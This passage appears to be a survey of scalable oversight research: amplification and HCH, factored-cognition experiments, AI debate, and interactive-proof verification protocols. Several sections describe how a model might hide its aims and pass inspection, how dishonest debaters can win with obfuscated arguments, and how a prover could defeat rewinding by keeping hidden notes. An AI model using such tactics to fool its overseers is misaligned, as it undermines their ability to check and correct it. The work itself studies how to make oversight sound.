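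### Hubinger's case for imitation

Hubinger prefers imitation because we know that, if it worked perfectly, X would become HCH, which consists entirely of people. The designers can choose those people and give them instructions, so any powerful search in the tree should come from people they trust. In reward-based amplification, each model is instead trained to win the approval of an H who consults the previous model. To trust the resulting tree, the designers would have to predict what each model does to win approval, and Hubinger thinks some models may well learn to game the scores.

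H could avoid this by scoring X's answer on how close it is to H's own, as in Hubinger's complexity proofs. The ideal result would then be HCH again. But a real H couldn't use such scores to train X to factor N, because H would have no factors to compare with X's.

The reply to Hubinger is that imitation also limits X to H's ways of splitting questions. If H factors a number by splitting the candidate factors into ranges, adding more copies of H won't produce one of the faster methods. The team of copies could try to invent a better method, but it would have to test ideas and keep those that led to good answers, and that search would again rely on checking. William_S argues that using scores as well as imitation has an advantage, because X could learn to split problems better than the people who first showed it how. He also warns that such an X might behave very differently from them. H could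 limit the search, but William_S thinks this may be hard without making the system less capable, and that people first need to work out what a safe limited search is.

This reply seems right about capability, but it doesn't affect Hubinger's argument about safety for problems that H can solve without much searching. Even for those problems, imitation doesn't remove the need for checking, because X might predict the team well during training and pursue some other aim afterwards. In Hubinger's versions of imitative amplification, H and copies of X therefore inspect the new model for deception or other catastrophic behaviour, using tools that reveal some of what happens inside it. They can inspect it at intervals, or make the results part of training throughout. Inspection throughout training might stop deception from developing, but it might also train X to pass the inspection.

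The inspectors have the same difficulty as someone looking for a hidden flaw in the tram program. Hubinger hopes they can check a simpler condition that rules out deception. For example, they might confirm that X chooses each answer by how close it is to HCH's, regardless of the answer's effects on the world.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, are less worried about imitation. They examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including the argument from deception, and think all six are flawed. Their conclusion applies to systems that imitate people, but X imitates a team made up largely of its own copies. The conclusion therefore supports Hubinger's choice only if the team remains as safe to imitate as the person in it.

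Hubinger also describes a mixture, in which X trains on both imitation and rewards but must stay within a fixed distance of HCH. How much the mixture relies on answers being easy to check depends on that distance. The table below compares what the four unmixed versions need.

| | Ideal HCH | Imitative amplification | Reward-based amplification | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must H be able to split? | The question itself | The question itself | The evaluation of X's answer | The evaluation of the outcome, leaving nothing out |
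| Must H recognise good answers? | Only if Hugh searches | Only if H searches | Yes | Yes, with assistants' help |
| Must H know what X knows about an answer? | No, there is no X | Not to produce an answer to copy | Yes | Yes |
| What must X manage during training? | Nothing | To copy the team closely enough | To give a good answer sometimes | To achieve a good outcome sometimes |
| Must someone check X for hidden aims? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
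| Can it factor N? | Yes | Only if X learns a shortcut | Only if X finds a method, but H can score the result | The same as reward-based amplification |
| Can it certify the tram program? | Yes, if Hugh recognises dangerous signals | Only with a proof, or a way to cover every case | Only with a proof that H can check | Only with a proof, or an assistant that finds every flaw |

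## Whether people can split hard questions into parts

Every version of amplification needs H to split something, either the question itself or the job of judging an answer. This relies on a premise about decomposition that is separate from the verification assumption. Stated in full, the premise is that for every question that matters:

1. H can write subquestions that are easier than the question and that make sense to someone who knows nothing else about it.
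2. Given correct answers to the subquestions, H can combine them into a correct answer.
3. The same is true of each subquestion, and so on down to questions that H can answer alone.
4. The tree is small enough, or regular enough, for X to learn what it would answer.

Ideal HCH doesn't need the fourth condition. Splitting the candidate factors of N into ranges meets the first three conditions but takes about 2⁵¹³ Hughs.

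Some questions, such as the sum of a column of figures, meet these conditions even though their answers are no easier to check than to produce. Others, such as a sudoku, have answers that are easy to check but hard to work out in separate pieces.

In *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. The first possible obstacle he listed was that some parts of human thinking may be "too big to safely learn from a human" and also impossible to split safely. This would be a problem even if many questions split well. For example, if a question about transit splits into twenty good subquestions and one that nobody knows how to divide, the final answer may depend on a guess about that one.

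### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Some people reach answers by steps they can't describe. The standard example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was once given this puzzle: The houses on a street are numbered 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house *x* have the same sum as those to its right. What are *n* and *x*?

A team of Hughs could solve this without any insight. A little algebra turns the condition into

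x² = n(n + 1)/2

The Hugh at the top gives each of the 451 possible values of *n* to a different copy, who works out the right-hand side and tests whether it is a perfect square. Only *n* = 288 passes, which gives *x* = 204.

Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on, which solved the puzzle for streets of every length. The continued fraction for √2 is one that does this. It produces the approximations 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408, and every second one, starting with 3/2, gives a street. Subtracting 1 from the top and halving the result gives *n*, and halving the bottom gives *x*, so 577/408 gives *n* = 288 and *x* = 204. When a friend asked how he did it, Ramanujan said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction. He said he had then asked himself which one, and "the answer came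 to my mind".

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) tests amplification with a thought experiment about an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. To oversee an AI system, H's team should know whatever the system knows, which the post calls "epistemically dominating" it. The post's author thought explicit verbal steps were good enough to verify results like Ramanujan's, since mathematicians have now proved nearly all of his claims, but saw no reason why such steps should reproduce the intuition that led to those results.

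One commenter guessed that HCH would have to work out how the theorem-prover worked and then reason in the same way. The commenter found this plausible but doubted that HCH would need only a fixed multiple of the effort the theorem-prover itself used, as Christiano had assumed, because untangling an opaque program could take far more. Another commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* disagreed that Ramanujan was so unusual, arguing that a system able to imitate today's winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, should be able to imitate him.

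This second reply is right about part of the problem. A perfect copy of Hugh has all of Hugh's intuitions, including those he can't explain, so if Hugh is a great mathematician, nobody has to write down how he does mathematics. The difficulty remains if X has picked up an intuition that Hugh lacks, or if an insight takes more time to form than one copy has. A commenter under Christiano's prize announcement described people who think about a problem for hours to years before a solution suddenly occurs to them. They can't observe how their brains built the concepts involved, so they couldn't tell a fresh copy how to continue from where they stopped.

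### A team that doesn't understand its own answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether anyone in the team would understand what the team was doing. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), he imagined copies of an agent who each live for one day, starting with only arithmetic and clever enough to reach algebra by the evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about second derivatives without writing out the enormous table of them. Acceleration is an easy metaphor for second derivatives, but Yudkowsky thought that no metaphor could explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for an engineer to use it, and that nobody who didn't know calculus would invent one.

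The only way he could see was for each copy to follow simple rules, like a clerk, while the copies together ran a program that understood calculus. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding the language. The copies' good intentions then make no difference to the result, because none of them can tell what the program's mathematics is for.

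Hubinger's proofs closely fit this description, so the strongest results about what HCH could compute apply to trees in which no Hugh uses any judgment about the answer.

Yudkowsky also doubted that amplification could take a system past its own limits. Suppose a network chooses better Go moves the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Training it to produce the results of longer runs immediately can't take it past that point unless it also gets outside information about who won. He thought a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things, but he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever invent the wheel.

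Christiano replied within the text, agreeing that a team of well-meaning agents can still do harm. He thought harm came from particular kinds of optimisation, so he planned to start with weak agents that contain none, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He also agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers. He attributed the remaining dispute to "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work", and wanted to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

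Yudkowsky's argument shows that the second condition above is too weak for safety. H has to understand why the subanswers support the final answer, because H's good intentions can't guide a result that H reaches by rote. The argument doesn't show that the copies could never reach calculus, since they could write textbooks for one another, although each reader would have only a day.

### Contracts, lasers and microcovids

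In 2022, in what he called an uncharitable rant, John Wentworth argued that anybody who had done intellectual work at a company of more than a dozen people would know that people split hard problems badly. He gave the example of a business owner and a lawyer who write a contract together. The owner doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what she wants. Wentworth expected an owner with legal training to write a much better contract on her own. People have had strong reasons to close this gap for centuries, but he thought they still had no general way to do it.

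An engineer who replied to him described how context gets lost. On his teams, ten people could design a better device than any one of them could, but only because they constantly explained things to each other, until their knowledge largely overlapped. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem in the laser was to change the algorithm. He thought the project would collapse if the ten were replaced by a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time. In HCH, the Hugh who is asked about the laser might never learn that there is an algorithm to change.

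Wei Dai replied that economists usually trace the inefficiencies of organisations to people's differing interests, whereas copies of one person have the same interests. Wentworth answered that people with a common goal still need to find out what everyone else knows. Another commenter supported him with the example of a shared house early in the covid pandemic, where the housemates trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules. They then replaced the rules with a charge of $1 per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease, and most of the negotiating stopped. The charge worked because it reflected how much an outing burdened the others, which nobody could easily work out alone. Wei Dai, who was sceptical about HCH for other reasons, replied that labour in HCH is free, so the work the copies do to inform each other may not matter. That is true of the ideal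 tree, but X has to learn to reproduce the results of all that work.

Rohin Shah argued that a company has to train each new employee in its way of working, whereas designers can develop an elaborate procedure once and use it with every copy of an AI system. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if so much depended on it, people should be testing such procedures on human teams. Shah also said that a hundred rounds of training, with two subquestions per question, approximate a team of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

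Wentworth's examples are good evidence that sensible people don't find good ways to split hard problems just by trying. They are weaker evidence about identical copies with a practised procedure, because nobody has ever employed such a team. Ought ran experiments with people to try to get more direct evidence.

### Passing a puzzle from person to person

Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists these experiments. The title is Ought's name for solving problems in small, self-contained pieces. One of the experiments, relay programming, used puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a short program. Each person worked on a puzzle for about ten minutes and left notes in a shared document for the next person, who read them and continued the work.

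A participant whose account Wentworth repeated said it went badly. People spent most of their turns catching up, and they duplicated each other's work. Eventually somebody, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. A participant who commented on *Solving math problems by relay* was more positive. He had found it helpful when people broke the solution into self-contained problems, but this wasn't always possible, for example when they had to find a bug.

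Before anyone played, Shah predicted that one hard puzzle would take a relay team at least fifty times as long as it would take him, or more than 250 hours of work. At ten minutes each, 250 hours would take 1,500 people. He thought a 45-minute puzzle was much more feasible, though perhaps only because the fifth person would ignore the first four and solve it. He would have been significantly more optimistic with thirty-minute turns.

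A relay isn't a good model of HCH, because each person in the line inherits the whole problem and can't send out a subquestion and wait for the answer. The participants were also different people with little practice at the game. But the relay did test whether people can pick up a piece of work from a written description alone, as the first condition requires, and they often couldn't.

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

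In *What we do and why* (2019), Ought wrote that one of its goals for the first half of that year had been to be able to gather "substantial evidence on the feasibility of factored cognition". By then, it had switched from asking people to split up the task of producing answers to asking them to split up the task of evaluating experts' work. This is a smaller demand, and recursive reward modelling makes the same one.

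The main results come from Ought (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that she considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. Whichever she believed, she then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and supporting quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. The judges, who hadn't read the review, each saw one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence for it. At least four people judged each step. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

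Ought analysed 49 such arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments and the best settings, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true. It rejected the other 14 true claims, and its overall accuracy was about 69%. With shorter arguments that had no subclaims, accuracy was 65%, and Ought couldn't tell whether the difference was real.

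Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and they were extreme. For each step, the method used almost the lowest estimate any judge gave and passed the step if that estimate was above 23%. With two less extreme settings, the method was right 59% and 55% of the time, compared with 51% for calling every claim false.

In one error, the judges accepted a false claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims, that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, each looked reasonable. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and the judges didn't notice that nothing in the evidence connected his excitement to the politics. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed her to use only quotations.

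In another case, the claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and in the quotations the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, which was clear from remarks scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters but hard to show in a 200-character quotation.

Ought thought that larger trees, better instructions and rebuttals in the experts' own words would help. These suggestions are reasonable, and the rule about quotations did make the task harder than necessary. But Ought hadn't tried them, and it hadn't shown that accuracy rises as the trees get deeper, which is what amplification most needs. A commenter on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* found the results not very conclusive and asked whether there would be more.

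### Summaries of whole novels

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried decomposition on a longer task, training versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. A program cut each book into sections. The model summarised each section, then summarised groups of summaries until only one was left. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. They judged a summary of summaries against the ones it was based on, so they could give feedback without reading the book.

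The researchers tested the models on 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The average human summary scored about 6. The best model reached that level about 5% of the time and scored 5 or higher about 15% of the time. Many of its summaries read like lists of events.

The model was weak by present standards, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do. The method also had two limits. First, the program always split the book in page order, so nobody had to think of a good way to divide it. Second, a clue in chapter 2 may matter only because of the murder in chapter 30. If the first summary leaves the clue out, a person who sees only the summaries can't tell that anything is missing.

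### How errors add up

Even if every split is good, small errors can ruin a large tree. Suppose each person asks three subquestions and the tree has six levels below the top. The number of people is

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,093

If 1,093 people each make a mistake 0.1% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that none of them does is 0.999¹⁰⁹³, or about 33%. The top answer may still be right if a mistake lower down doesn't matter, but nobody can count on that.

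Voting helps a great deal. Let three people work on each question and take the majority answer. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of them do, which has a probability of

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

The chance that every vote in the tree is right is then about 99.7%, for three times as much work. With a 5% error rate, three voters per question give only about a 0.04% chance that every vote is right, while nine give about 96%. Extra voters help a lot as long as people are usually right and their errors are independent.

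Errors made by copies of one person are unlikely to be independent. If Hugh misreads a question because of its wording, identical copies given the same question misread it too, and they all vote for the same wrong answer. Suppose only a tenth of the errors in the first calculation are of this kind, so that all three voters share a mistake on 0.01% of questions. The chance of a perfect tree falls from 99.7% to about 90%, and adding more voters won't raise it much. If the voters share every mistake, voting doesn't help and the chance is 33% again.

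Different people also make the same mistakes. Most of the judges in Ought's study leaned towards believing whatever claim they saw, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. Averaging more judges would not have removed this bias, so Ought got its best results by listening to the most sceptical ones.

### Misleading answers

The calculation also assumes that nobody chooses the errors. Wentworth described how a harmful answer might spread through HCH even if everyone in it meant well. A copy deep in the tree ignores its question, writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and gives an argument. Each copy above decides whether to pass this on. The most persuasive messages get furthest, whether or not they are true, and a huge tree produces a huge number of messages. A copy of X that has learned to mislead would be worse, because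 it could look for the wording most likely to get through.

Christiano planned for both kinds of failure. Reliability amplification would turn a system that fails with some small probability into one that fails much less often, for instance by combining the answers of several copies. Security amplification would reduce the number of inputs on which a system is likely to fail. Voting doesn't help with these inputs, because the copies all tend to fail on them. He therefore proposed meta-execution, which divides even the reading of a message among many copies, so that no copy sees enough of a misleading message to be misled by it.

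The commenter eric_langlois won $3,000 of Christiano's prize for an argument that this would be harder than it sounds. People who each carry out tiny steps can together run any program, as Hubinger's proofs also show. An attacker may therefore be able to succeed without fooling any single copy, by finding an input that the team as a whole runs as a program. Hackers already do something similar in return-oriented programming, where they string together harmless fragments of code already on the victim's computer.

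William Saunders, one of the researchers behind Ought's study of film reviews, added that copies who see very little of an input may be worse at noticing that it is malicious. If so, showing each copy less would make the whole team less safe, even though it makes each copy safer. It would probably also make the team less capable, because it causes the loss of context that the engineer complained about.

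### Language models with the steps supplied

With language models, researchers can easily run trees with many more steps than Ought could test with people. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* describes early experiments with GPT-3, which was poor at arithmetic. When the researchers split artificial arithmetic problems into parts for it, GPT-3 solved problems that it otherwise couldn't.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). The researchers used a fresh language model call for each move, with a prompt containing the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the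 next one. They sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, and discarded any that were too long or in the wrong format, since these flaws suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system made every move correctly.

A short calculation shows why this can work. Suppose a single answer is wrong 0.2% of the time. A model that never voted would make its first mistake after about 500 moves on average. If the correct answer and one wrong answer race for a three-vote lead, the chance that the wrong one wins is about

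(0.002/0.998)³ ≈ 0.000000008

The chance of even one wrong move in the whole puzzle is then less than 1%, again assuming that the errors are independent. If the model misread one particular position every time, more votes would only reinforce the wrong move. Discarding confused answers helps only when the confusion is visible in the answer.

The experiment is strong evidence that voting can control errors in very long tasks, but it provides almost no evidence about whether anyone can work out how to split a task. Programmers have long known the rule for the Towers of Hanoi, the researchers wrote it into the instructions, and a simple program can check every move. The 2018 experiments on artificial tasks also used a hand-written rule to do the splitting, and Shin and colleagues supplied the splits for their questions in 2026.

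The model that Gandhi and colleagues trained in 2026 comes closer to testing the premise, because it decided for itself what to delegate to its copies. Working with them, it did better on difficult research questions than a single model did, so a model can learn to split some open-ended questions usefully without anyone showing it how. However, it learned this from scores for its results, and the original difficulty with designing a transit system was that nobody knows how to score the design.

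## Debate and interactive proofs: checking a long argument by examining small parts

A tree of 1,093 people has to produce 1,093 answers to settle one question, while the judge of a debate tries to settle it after looking at only a few of them. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

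### A false total forces a false part

Suppose a city is planning eight tram lines, and the question is their total cost. The judge can add two numbers and look up one figure, but doesn't have time to check all eight lines.

| Line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ($ million) | 12 | 9 | 15 | 11 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 17 | 96 |

Alice claims that the total is 100. The debate goes like this:

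1. Alice has to divide her total between lines 1–4 and lines 5–8. The true figures are 47 and 49, but hers must add up to 100, so at least one must be false. She says 47 and 53.
2. Bob has added up the costs himself, so he challenges the 53. Alice divides it into 22 for lines 5 and 6 and 31 for lines 7 and 8.
3. Bob challenges the 31. Alice says 10 for line 7 and 21 for line 8.
4. Bob challenges the 21. The judge looks up line 8, finds 17, and Bob wins.

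Alice could have put the error somewhere else, but she could not have removed it, because true parts never add up to a false total. If she had given the true total, 96, she could have given true figures in every round, and Bob would have had nothing to challenge. The judge does three additions and looks up one cost. With a million figures, the debate would take 20 rounds. Checking a total normally takes as much work as adding up the figures, but the judge can check it with very little work when an honest opponent has done the whole sum.

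Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes below 2ⁿ. The fastest algorithm they knew takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps. Alice gives her count for the whole range and for each half, and Bob picks a half he says is wrong. They repeat this on the half he picked, and after *n* halvings they disagree about one number. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime. A long simulation can be debated similarly. Alice gives its state at the end and at the midpoint, Bob picks a half, and they continue until they disagree about a single step.

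Debates in ordinary language are less tidy. When asked where someone should go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither of them lists everything relevant to the choice. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of attacking Bali, she should have lost, because she would have been admitting that Bali was better than Alaska.

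### One path through HCH's tree

To see how powerful debate could be, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with H, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. H's power to settle a question *q* grows with the number of statements it hears:

| Statements | Form of the question | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One, from Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| One from Alice, then one from Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | One level above NP |
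| A number that grows polynomially with the size of *q* | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

The question of whether a safe tram program exists has the same form as the third row, with Bob looking for readings that break the program. A standard theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE can be written in the form shown in the last row. H can therefore answer any question in PSPACE correctly by judging a debate, if both debaters play perfectly.

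HCH can answer these questions too, but it has to visit far more of the tree. At five-in-a-row, its Hughs follow every legal move, whereas Alice and Bob play one game and the judge sees who wins. Whether the answer is right still depends on the whole tree. One path through it is good evidence only because two strong players chose that path, each looking for the other's weakest point. Debate therefore saves the judge's time by relying on the debaters to know which branch matters.

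Irving and colleagues described these results as analogies and had doubts about human judges. People may reject a true statement because it conflicts with their beliefs. A dispute about an advanced proof may end in a step full of terms the judge has never seen, although the judge might still be able to check its logic. They also thought the method works perfectly when evidence combines in a way as simple as addition, but weren't sure it works in general. The costs and benefits of a transit design don't combine this way.

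### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob won the argument about tram costs because he could do the whole sum himself. After running debates between people on physics questions, Barnes and Christiano described arguments in which the honest debater has no such advantage (*Debate update*, 2020). In these obfuscated arguments, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can tell which step is wrong.

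Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. Bob says, correctly, that the number has smaller factors. A fast test shows this without finding them, and Bob offers a proof that the test is reliable. Alice says it has none and supports this with two claims, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. At least one claim must be false, but Bob can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. If he could always tell which claim was false, he could keep halving the range until he had factored RSA-2048.

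Alice can also claim that one of the steps in Bob's proof is wrong and that she can't find it either. The judge then has two long arguments, each with a critic who says it contains an error but can't point to it. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think that this example would fool a careful judge, who could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They were more worried by the physics debates, in which people could build such arguments by a general recipe:

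1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong.
2. Make sure that the subclaim would support your answer if it were true, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
3. Argue that it is true and that your answer follows from it.
4. Defend the subclaim in the same way, and repeat.

After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano found no feature that reliably separated the resulting arguments from honest ones, which can also be long and fail because of a single error. Their evidence is a few worked examples rather than a measured success rate, but the method doesn't depend on anything specific to physics.

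The finding weakens Christiano's reply to Wentworth that people only need to confirm the flaws that AI systems find. In an obfuscated argument, anyone could confirm the flaw once it was found, but no debater can find it. Amplification has the same problem, because H may split a question into subquestions including one that X can't answer reliably, and the result can look just like that of a good split.

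Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can be trusted only if the argument is small enough for someone to find a single error in it, or robust enough that its conclusion is false only if many of its steps are false. They had earlier extended the class of problems debate can solve beyond PSPACE by adding cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent saved from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what was said afterwards. That result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters have only polynomial time, debate can solve only the problems in MA, which is roughly NP with a checker who may use random choices and has a small chance of error.

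### Debaters with limited time

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) looked for protocols in which an honest debater with polynomial time can beat a dishonest one with unlimited time. Their example is an AI system that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, but paying experts to read every draft in full would make training far too expensive.

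They describe the task as a written procedure with T steps, some of which ask a person for a judgment, such as whether a clause is clear. The debaters can argue about the procedure by halving it, as in the simulation example. If Alice reports a false result, Bob runs the procedure himself, finds where her account goes wrong, and leads the debate to that step. If the step is a human judgment, the verifier, a simple program that applies the rules of the debate, asks a person. When the procedure needs memory S and people's answers are fixed, the debaters do about T log T steps of work and the verifier does about S log T. The number of questions for people doesn't grow with T, so a thousand-page contract needs no more of them than a ten-page one.

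Bob has time to check every step here, so he can't get stuck on an obfuscated argument. He and Alice predict most of the human judgments from what they have learned about people, so during training people only have to answer the verifier's questions. After training, people aren't asked anything, and users accept Alice's output unless Bob objects.

People don't always give the same judgment, and Irving and colleagues had noticed that a dishonest debater could exploit randomness. Alice could choose an unlikely outcome at every step, each plausible by itself, and reach a result that would almost never happen. In the 2023 protocol for this case, Alice instead states the probability of each outcome, and random numbers from both debaters decide which one occurs. If Bob disputes a probability, the verifier estimates it by asking the question many times.

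Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate this protocol with its constants. It requires that small shifts in people's answers have a limited effect, so that changing each probability by δ changes the probability of the final result by at most Kδ. The verifier then takes

r = 192 d² log 100, where d = ⌈150K⌉

samples. Even with K = 1, that is about 20 million questions if the logarithm is natural. The number counts as constant because it doesn't depend on the length of the contract. Theorists rarely try to make such constants small, so a practical version might need far fewer, but the theorem alone doesn't show that a person's time would be enough.

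The protocol also assumes that the honest debater can write out the whole procedure in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach its answer by a short computation in its own terms, while the version that people could judge is far too long for it to produce. The debaters then have to use the short version as a guide to explore the long one, and Bob may again be unable to tell which branch is false.

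*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with this by giving Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows from a fast test that she is wrong, but he doesn't know where the smallest factor is, so he gives each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. His estimates imply that about one range does contain a factor, which contradicts Alice's conclusion. To beat him, she must know more than he does about some range, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. Bob's estimates only have to be "computationally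 indistinguishable" from the truth, meaning that no efficient method can tell them apart.

The drawback is that Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument. If all 1,000 of Alice's steps are true and Bob gives each a 99.9% chance, the judge can't easily tell that the right figure is 100%. The guarantee for honest provers therefore holds only for stable arguments, in which such small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano had asked for a similar kind of robustness. The protocol does much to keep false arguments from winning, but many long true arguments still can't win.

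### Why the proofs have to "relativize"

All these protocols need an honest Bob, but complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s how to check a computation without an honest opponent. In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a single prover, who may be lying. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a polynomial-time verifier can check any claim in PSPACE this way, with only a small chance of error. Debate reaches the same class, so the honest opponent may seem unnecessary.

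The standard proof of IP = PSPACE turns the steps of a computation into equations and tests them at random points. To do this, the verifier needs an exact description of every step, and nobody has one for a person's judgment of whether a clause is clear. Theorists treat such a judgment as an "oracle", a black box that answers questions without revealing how. A result "relativizes" if it stays true no matter which oracle the parties can consult. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the result for debate relativizes, unlike IP = PSPACE.

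Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) report in *How to Avoid Debate* that the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team thinks an interactive proof has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This seems right for any task that depends on human judgment, though a proof about ordinary computer code may not need to relativize.

Chen and colleagues also describe a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient protocol with a single prover can relativize for every computation. To see why, suppose a procedure asks a person a million unrelated questions and returns "yes" only if every answer is yes. The prover claims the result is "yes", but the answer to one question is no. A verifier who asks a thousand of the questions at random has a 0.1% chance of finding that question. Clever questions to the prover don't help, because the verifier can't work out from the other answers which one is no. In a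 debate, Bob points to the question and the verifier asks it.

### Doing without an honest opponent

Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid the assumption that one of the two AI systems is truthful. The limit rules out a method for every computation, so they restricted the computations. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. One of their protocols works roughly like this:

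1. The prover runs the computation, records every question and answer, and sends a short cryptographic code that fixes the record so that it can't be changed later.
2. The prover shows, by a known cryptographic method, that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
4. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

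If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. With ε = 1%, checking 460 random entries has about a 99% chance of finding a wrong one, whether the record has ten thousand entries or ten million. The code in the first step is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues have another protocol that works against provers with unlimited power, but it takes the verifier longer.

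They also consider oracles whose answers follow a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at very few points, so a single random question will almost certainly reveal whether the prover has used a wrong one. An ordinary database can take this form, but there is no obvious reason to expect that a person's judgments would.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer means little. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps with occasional human errors, but it doesn't help the verifier in the paper's own contract example. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if every clause is. If three people judge each clause, there are 3,000 answers, and a dishonest prover can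 hide one bad clause by changing just two of them. To have a 99% chance of finding at least one change, the verifier would have to check about 2,700 answers, while reading the whole contract once takes only 1,000 judgments. The protocol is good at catching unacceptable contracts only when they have many bad clauses.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of checking by saving and restoring an AI model's state. The verifier asks the prover about one entry in its record, restores the prover to its earlier state, and asks about another. The prover can't adjust its second answer to fit the first because it has no memory of the first. Rewinding replaces the cryptographic code, so the protocol works even against a prover with unlimited computing power. After the verifier reads the description of the computation once, its remaining work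 depends mainly on ε and the size of the input and output.

In a test with a small image classifier as the oracle, the verifier needed a median of about 76 questions to check computations that involved up to 67 million. The chance of accepting a false result was about one in a trillion. Random checks can give that much certainty from so few questions only if a false result requires roughly 30% of the answers to be wrong, unlike the case where only one clause is bad. Checking was faster than redoing the computation only when the computation involved more than about seven million questions. Rewinding also fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere the verifier doesn't restore, which would be hard to rule out for an AI agent with access to files or the internet.

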